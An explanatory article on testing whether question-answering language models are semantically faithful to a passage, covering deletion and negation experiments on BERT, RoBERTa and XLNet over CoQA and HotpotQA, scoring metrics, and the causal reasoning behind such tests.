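# Semantic faithfulness in question answering: testing language models by deleting or negating the text

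## Question answering over a text, and the models and datasets tested

In question answering over a text, a language model receives a passage and a question about it, and returns an answer that the passage should support. Researchers usually score a model by how often its answers match people's answers. A model can do well on that measure without using what the passage says. In *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*, Chaturvedi, Bhar and colleagues (2024) say such a model lacks semantic faithfulness, which means giving an answer about a text when, and only when, the text's meaning supports it. They test for it by deleting or negating the part of the text that supports the answer and checking whether the model's answer changes.

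Chaturvedi and colleagues' first example is a children's story about a white kitten named Cotton, who lives in a barn above where the farmer's horses sleep. The story says that Cotton wasn't alone there, and when asked "Did she live alone?", XLNet, a language model from 2019, correctly answers "no". Chaturvedi and colleagues then deleted the sentence about her not being alone and ended the story at that point. The next sentence would also have answered the question, since it says that Cotton shared her bed with her mother and five sisters, according to the full version reprinted in *SConU* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language models. The shortened story no longer settled whether Cotton lived alone, but XLNet still answered "no".

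The argument rests on thousands of questions that the researchers treated in the same way, not on this one example, which cannot rule out that the horses count as company. On the original story, "no" is marked correct whether XLNet used the sentence about Cotton's company or guessed. Accuracy on unaltered texts cannot distinguish the two cases, because the supporting sentence is always there. A model that answered "no" to every yes/no question in the dataset that contains the story would be right about 44% of the time, since 11.1% of all answers are "yes" and 8.7% are "no".

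### Models that select an answer

All the models in these experiments are transformers, neural networks that split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers). The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, so after the last layer the vector for a word such as "alone" can reflect words several sentences away.

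*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the oldest of the models. BERT is an encoder, which means that each token can draw on the tokens to its left and right. The smaller version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and the larger one has 24 layers and 340 million. Training has two stages. Pre-training hides 15% of the tokens in a large body of books and Wikipedia articles and adjusts the parameters until the network predicts the hidden tokens well. Fine-tuning starts from these parameters, adds a small output layer and continues training on labelled examples of a single task. For a standard question-answering dataset, fine-tuning took only about 30 minutes on one specialised processor.

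RoBERTa and XLNet followed in 2019. RoBERTa keeps BERT's design but was trained on roughly ten times as much text, according to Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci's *Compositional and Lexical Semantics in RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT*. XLNet learns by predicting tokens in shuffled orders. Chaturvedi and colleagues fine-tuned a small and a large version of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, six models in total. All six date from 2018 or 2019, and results on them may not carry over to later systems.

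These models do not compose their answers. Most of the time they select a span, a continuous stretch of the text. BERT does this with two extra vectors that it learns during fine-tuning, a start vector S and an end vector E. If T(i) is the final vector of token i, the probability that the answer starts there is

P(i) = exp(S·T(i)) / Σⱼ exp(S·T(j)),

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and the sum runs over all tokens in the text. The end works the same way with E. A span from token i to token j scores S·T(i) + E·T(j), and the model returns the span with the highest score. For "Where did she live?" the best start would be "in" and the best end "barn".

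The natural answer to "Did she live alone?" is not a span of the story, so researchers add further output heads, small layers that each turn the transformer's vectors into scores for one type of answer. Ju, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Technical report on Conversational Question Answering*, gave RoBERTa three additional scores, for "yes", "no" and "unknown", and normalized them together with the scores for token positions so that all the probabilities sum to one. To abstain, such a model has to score "unknown" above "yes", "no" and every possible span in the story.

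The same design has another head, which estimates whether each token belongs to the rationale, the passage that human annotators marked as supporting the answer. The model then scores "yes", "no" and "unknown" using a summary of the story that gives more weight to likely rationale tokens. Chaturvedi and colleagues used this design for BERT and RoBERTa, so those two models were explicitly trained to locate the evidence. If they keep their answers after the evidence is removed, a lack of such training can't be the reason. XLNet had no rationale head, but it had separate heads for numbers and for questions that offer a choice of options.

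### Models that write an answer

Instruction-tuned models generate text one token at a time and have had further training to follow requests in ordinary language. They need no fine-tuning on the dataset, because the user supplies the passage and the question in a prompt and the model writes a reply. *HalluShift* (2025), a paper on detecting false statements made by language models, gives models the Cotton story in this way, with the instruction "Answer the question concisely based on the context".

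Chaturvedi and colleagues tested two prompted models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. For the stories, the prompt consisted of the story, the two previous questions with their answers, and the current question. A prompted model has no output head for "unknown". It can abstain in any wording or answer with a caveat, so its replies are less constrained than those of the six fine-tuned models and harder to score. The widely used systems of 2026 are also prompted models.

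### CoQA and HotpotQA

The Cotton story comes from CoQA, a dataset of conversations about short texts. To build it, Reddy, Chen and Manning (2018) paired crowd workers, one to ask questions about a passage and one to answer them. The passages average 271 words and come from seven sources: children's stories, literature, school English exams, news, Wikipedia, Reddit and science articles. A conversation runs for about 15 questions, many of them very short ("Who?", "How many?"), and most make no sense without the earlier ones. When people saw one- and two-word questions without the preceding conversation, their performance fell from 86.4 to 19.9 points on a 100-point scale. With the last two questions and answers visible, it recovered to 85.3, which supports giving the models two previous turns, as the later experiments do.

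In CoQA, the answerer first highlighted a stretch of the passage, which became the rationale, and then edited it into a natural reply. This procedure yields enough evidence for the answer, but it gives the answerer no reason to mark every sentence that would support it. Anyone who deletes rationales from CoQA therefore has to deal with other sentences that support the same answer, as in the example of Cotton's mother and sisters.

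HotpotQA consists of single questions meant to require two Wikipedia paragraphs. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, showed crowd workers pairs of related paragraphs, asked them for a question that draws on both, and had them mark the sentences needed to answer it. In one example, the first paragraph is about an album by the band Malfunkshun, whose singer Andrew Wood, "later of Mother Love Bone", had died. According to the second, Wood died days before Mother Love Bone's album "Apple" was due for release. Answering the question requires naming the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before "Apple" came out. Other questions compare two things, such as whether two bands had the same number of members.

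Not every question meets the requirement for two paragraphs. In the Malfunkshun example, the first paragraph names a dead member of Mother Love Bone and his earlier band, so a reader could make a good guess without the second. In a sample of 100 questions, Yang and colleagues judged that about 6% needed only one paragraph and 2% had no answer in the text.

Each HotpotQA question comes with the two relevant paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. The fine-tuned models accept at most 512 tokens, so Chaturvedi and colleagues supplied only the two relevant paragraphs. The test sets are not public, and they report results on the development sets instead. These are the parts of the two datasets that they used:

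| | CoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the full dataset | about 127,000 | 112,779 |
| Training questions used | 108,647 | 90,447 |
| Development questions used | 7,983 | 7,405 |
| Answers that are spans | over 75% | over 90% |
| "Unknown" answers in training | 1.26% | none |
| "Unknown" answers in development | 0.83% | none |

As the last two rows show, abstaining is correct for only 1.26% of CoQA's training questions, about 1,370, and for none of HotpotQA's. Ordinary fine-tuning on HotpotQA can therefore only lower the score for "unknown", and a model that fails to abstain when the evidence is removed is doing what its training rewarded. Its answer is still unfaithful to the text, but one cause may be the training data, which has little to do with how well the model understands language.

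A second complication with HotpotQA is that all its paragraphs come from the English Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's pre-training text. The model may therefore have already learned a fact and answer from memory even after the sentence stating it is deleted from the input. The problem is smaller in CoQA because invented stories, such as the one about Cotton the kitten, are not in Wikipedia, though about a fifth of its passages do come from there. Newer models have probably seen even the Cotton story in training, since the story and its answers are public and papers such as *SConU* and *HalluShift* print the story at length. Both datasets are still useful for comparison with older work. *KGCaRe* (2026), for instance, evaluates question answering with large language models on 500 HotpotQA questions.

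### Exact match and F1

Exact match, the stricter of the two usual measures, gives an answer 1 point if it is identical to a human answer and 0 otherwise, after the scorer has removed differences such as punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that occur in the human answer) and recall (the share of the human answer's words that occur in the model's):

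F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In the copy of CoQA on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, the Cotton story has four human answers to the question "Where did she live?". Three are "in a barn" and one is "in a barn near". Suppose a model answers "in a barn near a farm house". Removing the articles leaves five words (in, barn, near, farm, house). Two of the five match "in a barn", so precision against that answer is 2/5 = 0.4. Both remaining words of the human answer appear, so recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 1 / 1.4 = 0.57. Against "in a barn near", precision is 3/5 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.75.

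CoQA's scoring rule then leaves out each human answer in turn, takes the best F1 against the remaining three, and averages the four results. The three rounds that include the one human answer with "near" each give 0.75 and the fourth gives 0.57, so the final F1 is 0.71. Exact match is 0, although the story fully supports the model's answer.

Exact match and F1 both penalise differences in wording, which affects prompted models most. If a prompted model replies "No, she lived with her mother and sisters" where the human answer is "no", exact match is 0 and F1 is only 0.22. A low score for a prompted model can therefore mean either wrong answers or correct but wordy ones.

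Human answers to CoQA questions reach an F1 of 88.8 when compared with each other. The best system in the original paper scored 65.4. By September 2019, 13 months after that paper, Ju and colleagues had reached 90.4 with a single RoBERTa model. The human score measures how closely people agree in their choice of words, so passing it is less impressive than it sounds. Asked whether Jenny liked her new room, one person answered "yes" and another "she loved it". Both answers are right, but their F1 against each other is 0 because they share no words.

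### Earlier evidence of shortcuts

Doubts about such scores predate CoQA. A shortcut is a surface cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset without any use of the meaning. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, showed how much models relied on shortcuts by appending a distracting sentence to paragraphs from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia. One paragraph names John Elway as the quarterback who won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the added sentence gives Jeff Dean the jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Asked who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a model that had correctly answered "John Elway" switched to "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when the researchers picked the most damaging sentence for each model. With a sentence picked at random, four of the models still lost about 32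 points on average, while people lost 3.4. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, withheld either the passage or the question. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of simple reading exercises, models that received only the passage got more than half the answers right. SQuAD was harder to answer with part of the input missing, so the extent of the problem depends on the dataset. Staliūnaitė and Iacobacci found an example in CoQA, a story in which cereal is winning a race in a bowl of milk. Asked who is a good swimmer, BERT named a person mentioned at the start of the story, but it answered correctly when they replaced "cereal" with "Mark".

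## What semantic faithfulness means and what an intervention can show

A good model keeps its answer when one of Jia and Liang's distracting sentences is added to the text, because the answer is still right, but gives it up when the rationale is deleted, because the text no longer supports it. Chaturvedi and colleagues state exactly when an answer should change by using entailment, a notion from formal semantics, the study of meaning with logical tools. A text T entails a sentence φ, written T ⊨ φ, if φ is true in every situation in which all of T is true. "A blue car is in front of a red house" entails that a car is in front of a house, but not that anyone is sitting in the car.

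The definition needs three more symbols. T, Q ⊩ φ means that φ is an answer to the question Q and follows from what T means. M(T) is the model's version of T's meaning, so M(T), Q ⊩ φ means that the model replies φ when someone asks it Q about T. The double arrow ↔ joins two sentences that are either both true or both false. Now take two answers to Q that are equivalent given the text (T ⊨ φ ↔ ψ) and a second question that is equivalent to the first (T ⊨ Q ↔ Q′). The model is semantically faithful to T if and only if both of these conditions hold:

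(1) T, Q ⊩ φ if and only if M(T), Q ⊩ ψ

(2) M(T), Q ⊩ ψ if and only if M(T), Q′ ⊩ ψ

Condition (1) links the model's answers to the text in both directions, so it rules out both answering when the text lacks the needed information (over-answering) and abstaining when the text contains the answer (over-abstention). Condition (2) requires the model to give the same answer to equivalent questions. Questions are neither true nor false, so Q ↔ Q′ here means that they have the same set of answers given T.

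In the blue car example, the text supports the answer "no" to "Was the car red?". A model might reply "yes" because the word "red" occurs in the text, which would violate condition (1). Under condition (2), it must also answer "no" to "Was there a red car?". The model may choose among equivalent answers. If asked what the car was in front of, it may reply "a house" or "a red house". "The car is blue" is also true whenever the text is, but it would not be an acceptable reply because it doesn't answer the question.

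Logic alone does not always settle whether a text supports an answer. The sentence about the blue car does not logically rule out a second, red car nearby, but most readers would answer "no" to "Was there a red car?". Chaturvedi and colleagues call answerhood an "intuitive" relation and treat their definition as a norm for how models should follow human judgments about language. Anyone who applies the definition therefore has to rely on readers' judgment of what a text supports.

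### What the definition requires after a change

Deletion turns T into a shorter text d(T). By definition, the deleted passage carries information that is necessary and sufficient, given the rest of T, for the answer ψ, so T supports ψ and d(T) does not. Under condition (1), a model given d(T) must therefore not answer ψ. It must also not give any other answer that d(T) fails to support, so it can only abstain. For example, if deletion leaves "a car is in front of a red house" and the question is what colour the car was, answering "red" is as unfaithful as answering "blue".

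Negation produces a text n(T) that supports the opposite answer, ¬ψ. For the question "Was Cotton white?", Chaturvedi and colleagues replace "there lived a little white kitten named Cotton" with "there lived a little kitten named Cotton. Cotton was not white." Condition (1) now excludes "yes" and requires "no". A model should abstain after a deletion, but abstaining after a negation is a failure because the new text contains an answer.

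### Explanations and facts

In much of the literature, faithfulness is a property of explanations. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the word for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A model can have this kind of faithfulness without being faithful to the passage, and vice versa. For example, if a passage lacks the answer and the model supplies it from stored knowledge and says so, the explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning but the answer is not faithful to the passage.

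The two lines of research also use similar interventions, so they are easy to confuse. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) tests the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Its interventions include keeping only the first third of that reasoning, replacing every character with a dot, and replacing one word with its antonym. These tests alter the model's own words and measure how much its confidence in its answer depends on them.

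Semantic faithfulness is also different from factual truth. One HotpotQA question asks whether Hot Rod and The Memory of Our People are both magazines. They are, but Chaturvedi and colleagues changed the text to describe the second as a book. The answer faithful to the changed text is "no", even though "yes" is still factually true. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also includes tests that use texts altered to contradict the facts, so that a model cannot do well on them by knowing the facts.

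### Does a persistent answer show that the model ignored the text?

Chaturvedi and colleagues draw a causal conclusion from deletion. Their argument has the following steps:

1. The model gives the correct answer when the text contains the rationale.
2. The same model gives the same answer when the rationale is gone.
3. One thing causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first.
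4. Therefore the rationale did not cause the model's answer to the original text.

The first two steps are observations. Researchers can observe step 2 because they can rerun a neural network on the edited text with every parameter unchanged. In history or medicine, step 2 would be a conjecture, because nobody can rerun events without the supposed cause.

Step 3 is the weak point. It resembles a definition that David Hume gave in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis built the best-known modern theory of causation around the same idea in 1973. But Lewis did not accept step 3 as it stands. He held that this kind of dependence is enough for causation but not necessary for it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains. In the standard counterexample, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second,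 seeing her pull the trigger, holds back. The first assassin caused the death, even though it did not depend on her action, because the second would have shot him if she had not.

A model may use the rationale when it is present and fall back on a guess, stored knowledge or another passage when it is not. XLNet could have taken "no" from the sentence saying that Cotton wasn't alone, then guessed "no" from the wording of the question when that sentence was deleted. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude that the rationale is not a cause, but the experiment supports only their weaker claim about rationales, that "at least they are not necessary for computing the answer."

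Backup causes are a practical concern in neural networks. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) cites documented cases in which removing one component of a language model causes another to produce the same effect. A related problem is overdetermination, in which two sufficient causes act at once, as when Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a bottle together. Removing either rock alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one cause at a time misses both. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in large language models, where causes more often have additive effects. He discusses components inside networks, but the same reasoning applies to sentences in a text.

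Lewis's own solution was to look for a chain of dependence. The death depends on the bullet in mid-flight, since by then the second assassin has given up, and the bullet depends on the first assassin's action. For a language model, such a chain would run from the rationale through the internal vectors to the answer. An experiment that changes only the input cannot reveal it. A chain of dependence can also suggest a cause where there isn't one. Mueller retells the case of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. Ducking depended on the boulder and survival depended on ducking, but nobody would say that the boulder saved his life.

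Mueller advises inserting causes as well as removing them. With a text, this means adding the rationale to a passage that otherwise gives no support for the answer and seeing whether the answer appears. Removing the rationale tests whether it is necessary for the answer, while inserting it tests whether it is sufficient. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) measures both for single words. In "I hate women", which a classifier labels hateful, the necessity of "women" is the share of versions with that word changed that get a different label. Its sufficiency is the share of versions with the other words changed that keep the label. The two measures can differ widely, and *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), for example, identifies features that are necessary for a label but not sufficient.

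A model that keeps its answer after a successful deletion violates condition (1), because the shortened text doesn't support that answer. This is true despite the doubt about step 3, and whatever the model did on the original text. It remains uncertain whether the model used the rationale in the original text.

### When the deletion itself fails

In one CoQA story, a schoolchild called Sandy says, "My father has lost his job". Later a friend, Jane, mentions having heard that Sandy's father has lost his job. The answer to the question "Who was unemployed?" is Sandy's father. Deleting Sandy's line leaves Jane's, so the intervention fails to remove the support for the answer, and a faithful model has to keep that answer. Chaturvedi and colleagues found a few such cases in CoQA. The repetition always came after the rationale, so they cut each story off at the end of the rationale.

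A changed answer is just as easy to misread. Deleting a sentence can leave a pronoun that refers to nobody, or an abrupt jump between topics, and a model may abstain because the text looks damaged. Language models also learn which words are likely to follow which, so a clumsily inserted "not" can change the output just by making the sequence improbable. Chaturvedi and colleagues give this as a reason to have people write the changes. A useful control would be to delete an irrelevant sentence of about the same length. If the model then abstains just as often, its abstentions are weak evidence that it relied on the rationale.

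These are the possible results for a model that answered correctly before the change, assuming that the edited text really does lack or contradict the original answer:

| Change | Reply to the edited text | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Same answer | The reply is unfaithful, and the rationale was not necessary for it | Whether the model used the rationale when it was present |
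| Deletion | Abstention | The reply is faithful | Whether missing evidence or damaged text caused it |
| Deletion | A different answer | The reply is unfaithful, although the deletion had an effect | Whether the lost meaning or the altered wording had that effect |
| Negation | Same answer | The reply is unfaithful | Whether the model missed the new content or overrode it from memory |
| Negation | Opposite answer | The reply is faithful | Whether the model followed the meaning or a cue such as "not" |
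| Negation | Abstention | The reply is unfaithful, although the change had an effect | Whether the model detected the contradiction or only an odd text |

### Measuring the effect by degrees

A model may keep its answer while becoming much less confident in it, and the table hides this. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human-marked rationales, proposed a score that captures it. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its original answer on the full input x, and m(x∖r) the probability it gives to the same answer after the removal of the rationale r. Then

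comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r).

A companion score, sufficiency, is m(x) − m(r), the drop in m when only the rationale is kept. A low value is better because it means the rationale alone supports the answer.

Suppose a model answers "no" to "Did she live alone?" with probability 0.90 on the full story, 0.60 without the rationale and 0.85 on the rationale alone. Comprehensiveness is 0.30 and sufficiency is 0.05. Comparing only the answers would show no change, because "no" is still the most probable reply without the rationale, but the rationale clearly contributed. If the probability without the rationale were 0.89, comprehensiveness would be 0.01, which would be little sign of a contribution. Negative comprehensiveness would mean that the model became more confident when the rationale was removed. Lewis extended his theory in the same way to causes that only raise the chance of an effect.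 The effect depends on the cause if the effect would have been much less likely without the cause.

DeYoung and colleagues designed the score to test explanation methods, by deleting the words a method picks out as important to the model. Chaturvedi and colleagues use the same calculation to test the model itself, and they delete text that people marked. DeYoung and colleagues also report scores for randomly chosen words as a baseline. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, removing words that a method called LIME ranked as important lowered a BERT-based model's probability by 0.213 on average, compared with 0.029 for random words.

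Measuring changes in probability does not remove the problem of backup causes. In the example of Sandy's father, deleting either statement alone might barely lower the answer's probability, while deleting both might lower it a great deal. DeYoung and colleagues warn that human rationales are sufficient by definition but may not include all the evidence, and for some datasets they paid for a second round of annotation that marked all of it. A rationale can also score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness. According to *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), this means the evidence is enough on its own, but the model could have reached the same label from other cues.

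### The objection from unusual inputs

Deleting part of a text may produce an input unlike anything in the model's training data. Hooker and colleagues had argued that if accuracy falls on such inputs, either the lost information or the unfamiliar format could be the cause. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this unconvincing for a single trained model. They reason that if the prediction changes when part of the input is replaced, the replacement caused the change, and that a model trained on such edited inputs would be a different model.

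They offer a stronger version of this worry. People expect such a test to reveal what a model has learned from its data, but on inputs unlike any in training, the output depends heavily on things nobody meant to measure, such as the parameters' random starting values. Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with BERT's mask symbol creates an input that never occurred in this training, so the model's reaction to it is largely accidental. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) supports the worry, reporting that scores based on masking words can differ dramatically between models that share an architecture and perform about equally well.

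Hase and colleagues' remedy is to make edited inputs familiar to the model by adding to each training batch a copy of every example with 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. Accuracy on intact inputs falls by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets, while accuracy on edited inputs rises by up to 22.9 points. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the average comprehensiveness score for rationales found by random search drops from 55.8 to 31.6 percentage points. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier figures.

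Using this remedy unchanged in question answering would be a mistake. The shortened copies keep their original labels, so the model learns to keep its answer as the evidence is removed, which a deletion test counts as failure. Some of the drop in comprehensiveness may come from this learned behavior rather than from greater familiarity.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, use a similar method with more safeguards. During fine-tuning, they mask a random share of the words, from none to all, in half of each batch. They then run a statistical test for whether a masked input resembles the inputs the model was trained on. The test can detect inputs that don't but, as they acknowledge, cannot prove that an input does. They also recompute which words matter after each round of masking, because a redundant word can become important once the word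 that duplicates it is masked. Their method avoids retraining a model for every set of removed words, which would take a lot of computation and would measure a different model from the one of interest. It still requires special fine-tuning, so it cannot test a finished model without changing it.

For deletion interventions, the objection weakens causal conclusions about the original text much more than it weakens the claim that the model is unfaithful. Deleting whole sentences usually leaves a shorter, readable text, not a string of mask symbols. Users also routinely supply documents that lack the answer they want, so a model has to handle such texts regardless of what its training rewarded.

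### Is it fair to expect a model to withhold what it knows?

Under the definition, a correct answer from memory is unfaithful when the text doesn't support it. Many users would still want that answer, and whether the model should give it depends on what they asked for. *Task Matters* (2025) illustrates this with two prompts about jobs in a place called Kodimunai. One tells the model to answer strictly from the given passage. The other supplies a passage about residents working in fields such as IT and medicine, but tells the model to ignore it and give its own belief, which is that they work in fishing. "Fishing" is the expected answer to the second prompt, but it would be an error if the model had been told to use only the passage.

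Zhang and colleagues count a correct answer given without sufficient text as "leakage" of stored knowledge, because they expect a faithful model to follow the instruction to use only the context. Chaturvedi and colleagues mention no such instruction in their prompts. A prompted model that fills a gap in the text from memory in their experiments is therefore unfaithful in the defined sense, even though it has not disobeyed an instruction.

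How fair the demand is also depends on the text. Cotton's story is invented, so only the story can properly settle a question about Cotton, but for a HotpotQA question about a real album or company, general knowledge is a legitimate source unless the user has excluded it. A model could serve both kinds of user by saying that the passage does not contain the answer, then giving what it knows and clearly stating that this comes from elsewhere.

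Models also do not reliably fall back on memory when a text lacks the answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues on questions that six language models could answer without a text, such as "Who directed The Dark Knight?". When an unrelated passage came before the question, the models abandoned the answer they had learned in more than 60% of cases. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether an answer that stays the same after deletion came from memory, for instance by asking the question with no text.

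## Deletion experiments on fine-tuned models

Chaturvedi and colleagues fine-tuned six models on unaltered texts, deleted the rationales from the test texts and counted how often the models still gave the original answer. The models did so for 44% to 58% of questions on CoQA and 48% to 70% on HotpotQA. A model that always abstained when the evidence was gone would score about 1% on CoQA, where a few questions had "unknown" as their original answer, and 0% on HotpotQA. The models therefore often answer when they should abstain. The reason is harder to establish, because the researchers had to put the correct answer back into most of the shortened texts, and because training had given the models few or no cases in which abstaining was right.

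### Four versions of each story

For CoQA, the first version is the original story. The second cuts the story off after the sentence containing the rationale, which removes later repetitions, such as Jane's remark that Sandy's father has lost his job. The third also drops every sentence that contains part of the rationale. This leaves no text if the rationale begins in the first sentence, so the researchers discarded such questions and kept 7,271 of the 7,983 development questions.

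Deletion creates a technical problem for models that answer by selecting a span of the text. In an example that Chaturvedi and colleagues made up, Alan works in an office and goes to a nearby park after work, and the question is where he goes after work. Deleting the second half of this story also deletes the word "park". A span-selecting model can then no longer return "park", so its score would automatically fall to zero, even if it had never used the deleted sentence and was only looking for the name of a place. To prevent this, the researchers added the original answer to the end of the shortened story: "Alan works in an office. park." The right response is still "unknown", since the text no longer connects the park with where Alan goes after work.

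They added a fragment only where the shortened story no longer contained the answer, which was the case for 5,351 of the 7,271 CoQA questions (74%) and 5,855 of the 7,119 HotpotQA questions (82%). For most questions, the experiment therefore combines a deletion with an insertion. The remaining questions have answers such as "yes" or "no", which need no span, or answers that still occur in the shortened story.

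The fourth version replaces the fragment with a sentence written by gpt-3.5-turbo, a prompted model from OpenAI. The sentence must contain the answer. The model met this requirement for 4,329 of the 5,351 CoQA questions and 5,457 of the 5,855 HotpotQA questions, and the researchers dropped the rest. HotpotQA has no truncated version because the researchers found no repeated evidence in its texts.

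### Scores with and without the rationale

The tables give the percentage of replies that exactly match the original answer, with the percentage of abstentions in brackets. In the two right-hand columns of each table, a high score is bad.

| CoQA | Original story | Truncated story | Rationale deleted | Generated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 66.3 (2.0) | 67.1 (2.2) | 48.2 (2.0) | 44.3 (7.1) |
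| BERT-large | 71.1 (2.0) | 72.1 (2.3) | 57.8 (3.8) | 46.3 (8.8) |
| RoBERTa-base | 70.8 (2.0) | 71.1 (2.6) | 51.1 (16.9) | 28.2 (14.3) |
| RoBERTa-large | 77.7 (1.7) | 77.3 (2.7) | 55.7 (22.4) | 32.0 (22.2) |
| XLNet-base | 74.8 (1.1) | 74.2 (1.1) | 48.0 (14.0) | 45.3 (13.5) |
| XLNet-large | 78.9 (0.9) | 78.5 (2.6) | 44.3 (31.7) | 42.4 (26.2) |

| HotpotQA | Original text | Rationale deleted | Generated sentence |
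|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 56.7 (0.2) | 48.5 (4.6) | 52.2 (4.3) |
| BERT-large | 59.6 (0.2) | 53.8 (5.6) | 54.2 (5.4) |
| RoBERTa-base | 56.7 (0.2) | 59.1 (0.9) | 15.7 (0.9) |
| RoBERTa-large | 64.5 (0.2) | 70.0 (2.8) | 18.4 (3.9) |
| XLNet-base | 60.1 (0.1) | 53.0 (0.7) | 53.9 (1.2) |
| XLNet-large | 66.1 (0.2) | 59.1 (0.6) | 53.7 (9.1) |

Truncating the story changes the CoQA scores by at most one point. Deleting the rationale as well lowers them by between 14 points (BERT-large) and 34 points (XLNet-large). The drop therefore comes from the deletion and not from shortening the story, but it is much smaller than it should be.

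Exact match understates the problem, because giving a new wrong answer is as unfaithful as repeating the old one. With the rationale deleted, the models failed to abstain in 68% to 98% of cases on CoQA and 94% to 99% on HotpotQA. BERT-base abstained on about 2% of CoQA questions both with and without the rationale.

RoBERTa-large matches the original HotpotQA answer more often without the evidence (70.0%) than with it (64.5%), although its F1 falls from 80.0 to 75.2. Exact matches rise from about 4,780 to 4,980, so the model got at least 200 questions "correct" only after the deletion. A likely explanation is that the fragment left at the end of the shortened text shows where the answer begins and ends. For example, one question asks how many hypermarkets a chain operated, and the human answer is "1,462". On the full text, a model that selects "1,462 hypermarkets" gets no credit for an exact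 match. In the shortened text, "1,462" stands alone at the end, so a model that selects the whole fragment gets full credit. RoBERTa-base shows the same pattern, with exact match rising from 56.7 to 59.1 while F1 falls from 72.0 to 66.2.

Chaturvedi and colleagues also conclude that large models mostly handle deletion worse than small ones. In five of the six comparisons, the large version gives the original answer more often after deletion; the exception is XLNet on CoQA. But large models also answer more questions correctly before deletion, so they have more correct answers to keep. Dividing the CoQA score after deletion by the score on the truncated story gives 72% for both sizes of RoBERTa. For BERT the ratio rises with size, from 72% to 80%, and for XLNet it falls from 65% to 56%. All three large models abstain more often on CoQA than their small versions. The evidence that large models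 handle deletion worse therefore comes mainly from HotpotQA, where fragments are most common and training included no "unknown" answers.

### Three questions from the appendix

Chaturvedi and colleagues believe that the models rely on superficial cues. For instance, a model asked "What color was X?" might look for a colour word near a mention of X. They illustrate this behaviour with 14 deletion examples. The model kept its answer in all of them, so the examples show which cues were available to it but not how common each cue is.

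In the first example, an elderly woman stands at the door with a little boy, and the deleted sentence says that she holds a paper carrier bag in her other hand. The shortened story ends with the fragment "paper carrier bag." The question is "What?", and it follows the question "Is she carrying something?" with the answer "yes". BERT-base receives these earlier turns too, so its input still includes the fact that she is carrying something. The fragment names the one obvious thing to carry, and most people would make the same guess. This case is therefore weak evidence about whether BERT-base used the deleted sentence when it was there.

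The second is a HotpotQA question about which dog has Gordon and Irish Setters among its ancestors, the Manchester Terrier or the Scotch Collie. Deletion removes the sentences that name the two breeds, and the fragment restores only "Scotch Collie". BERT-large has no output head for choosing between options, so it has to select a span from the text. "Manchester Terrier" no longer occurs there, so the correct answer is the only one of the two options it can select. The remaining sentences also hint at the answer by describing long-haired and short-haired collies and their descent from herding dogs.

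The model makes a worse error in the third example, which uses a generated sentence. A story about a puppy called Rudy and his friend Thomas originally says that they had been friends for almost a year. gpt-3.5-turbo replaced this with a sentence in which an unnamed speaker has not seen their family in almost a year because of the pandemic. Asked how long Rudy and Thomas have been friends, XLNet-large still answered "almost a year". The phrase is the only length of time in the story, so a model could find it by matching the type of answer to the question, without understanding that the new sentence is about other people.

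### How much the reinserted answer matters

The generated sentences test whether models select a fragment only because a bare phrase looks odd after a finished sentence. That oddness was not the main reason BERT and XLNet selected the fragments. When a sentence replaces the fragment, their exact match stays within about five points, except for BERT-large on CoQA, which loses 11.5 points.

The fragment matters a great deal for RoBERTa. Its effect is larger than the overall HotpotQA scores suggest, because 1,264 questions needed no fragment and have the same text in both versions. RoBERTa-large returned the original answer to about 4,983 questions in the version with fragments and 1,237 in the version with generated sentences. The identical questions contribute equally to both totals, so the difference of 3,746 must come from the other 5,855 questions. RoBERTa-large therefore returned the original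 answer to at least 64% of those questions when the text included the fragment, but to at most 23% when it included a generated sentence.

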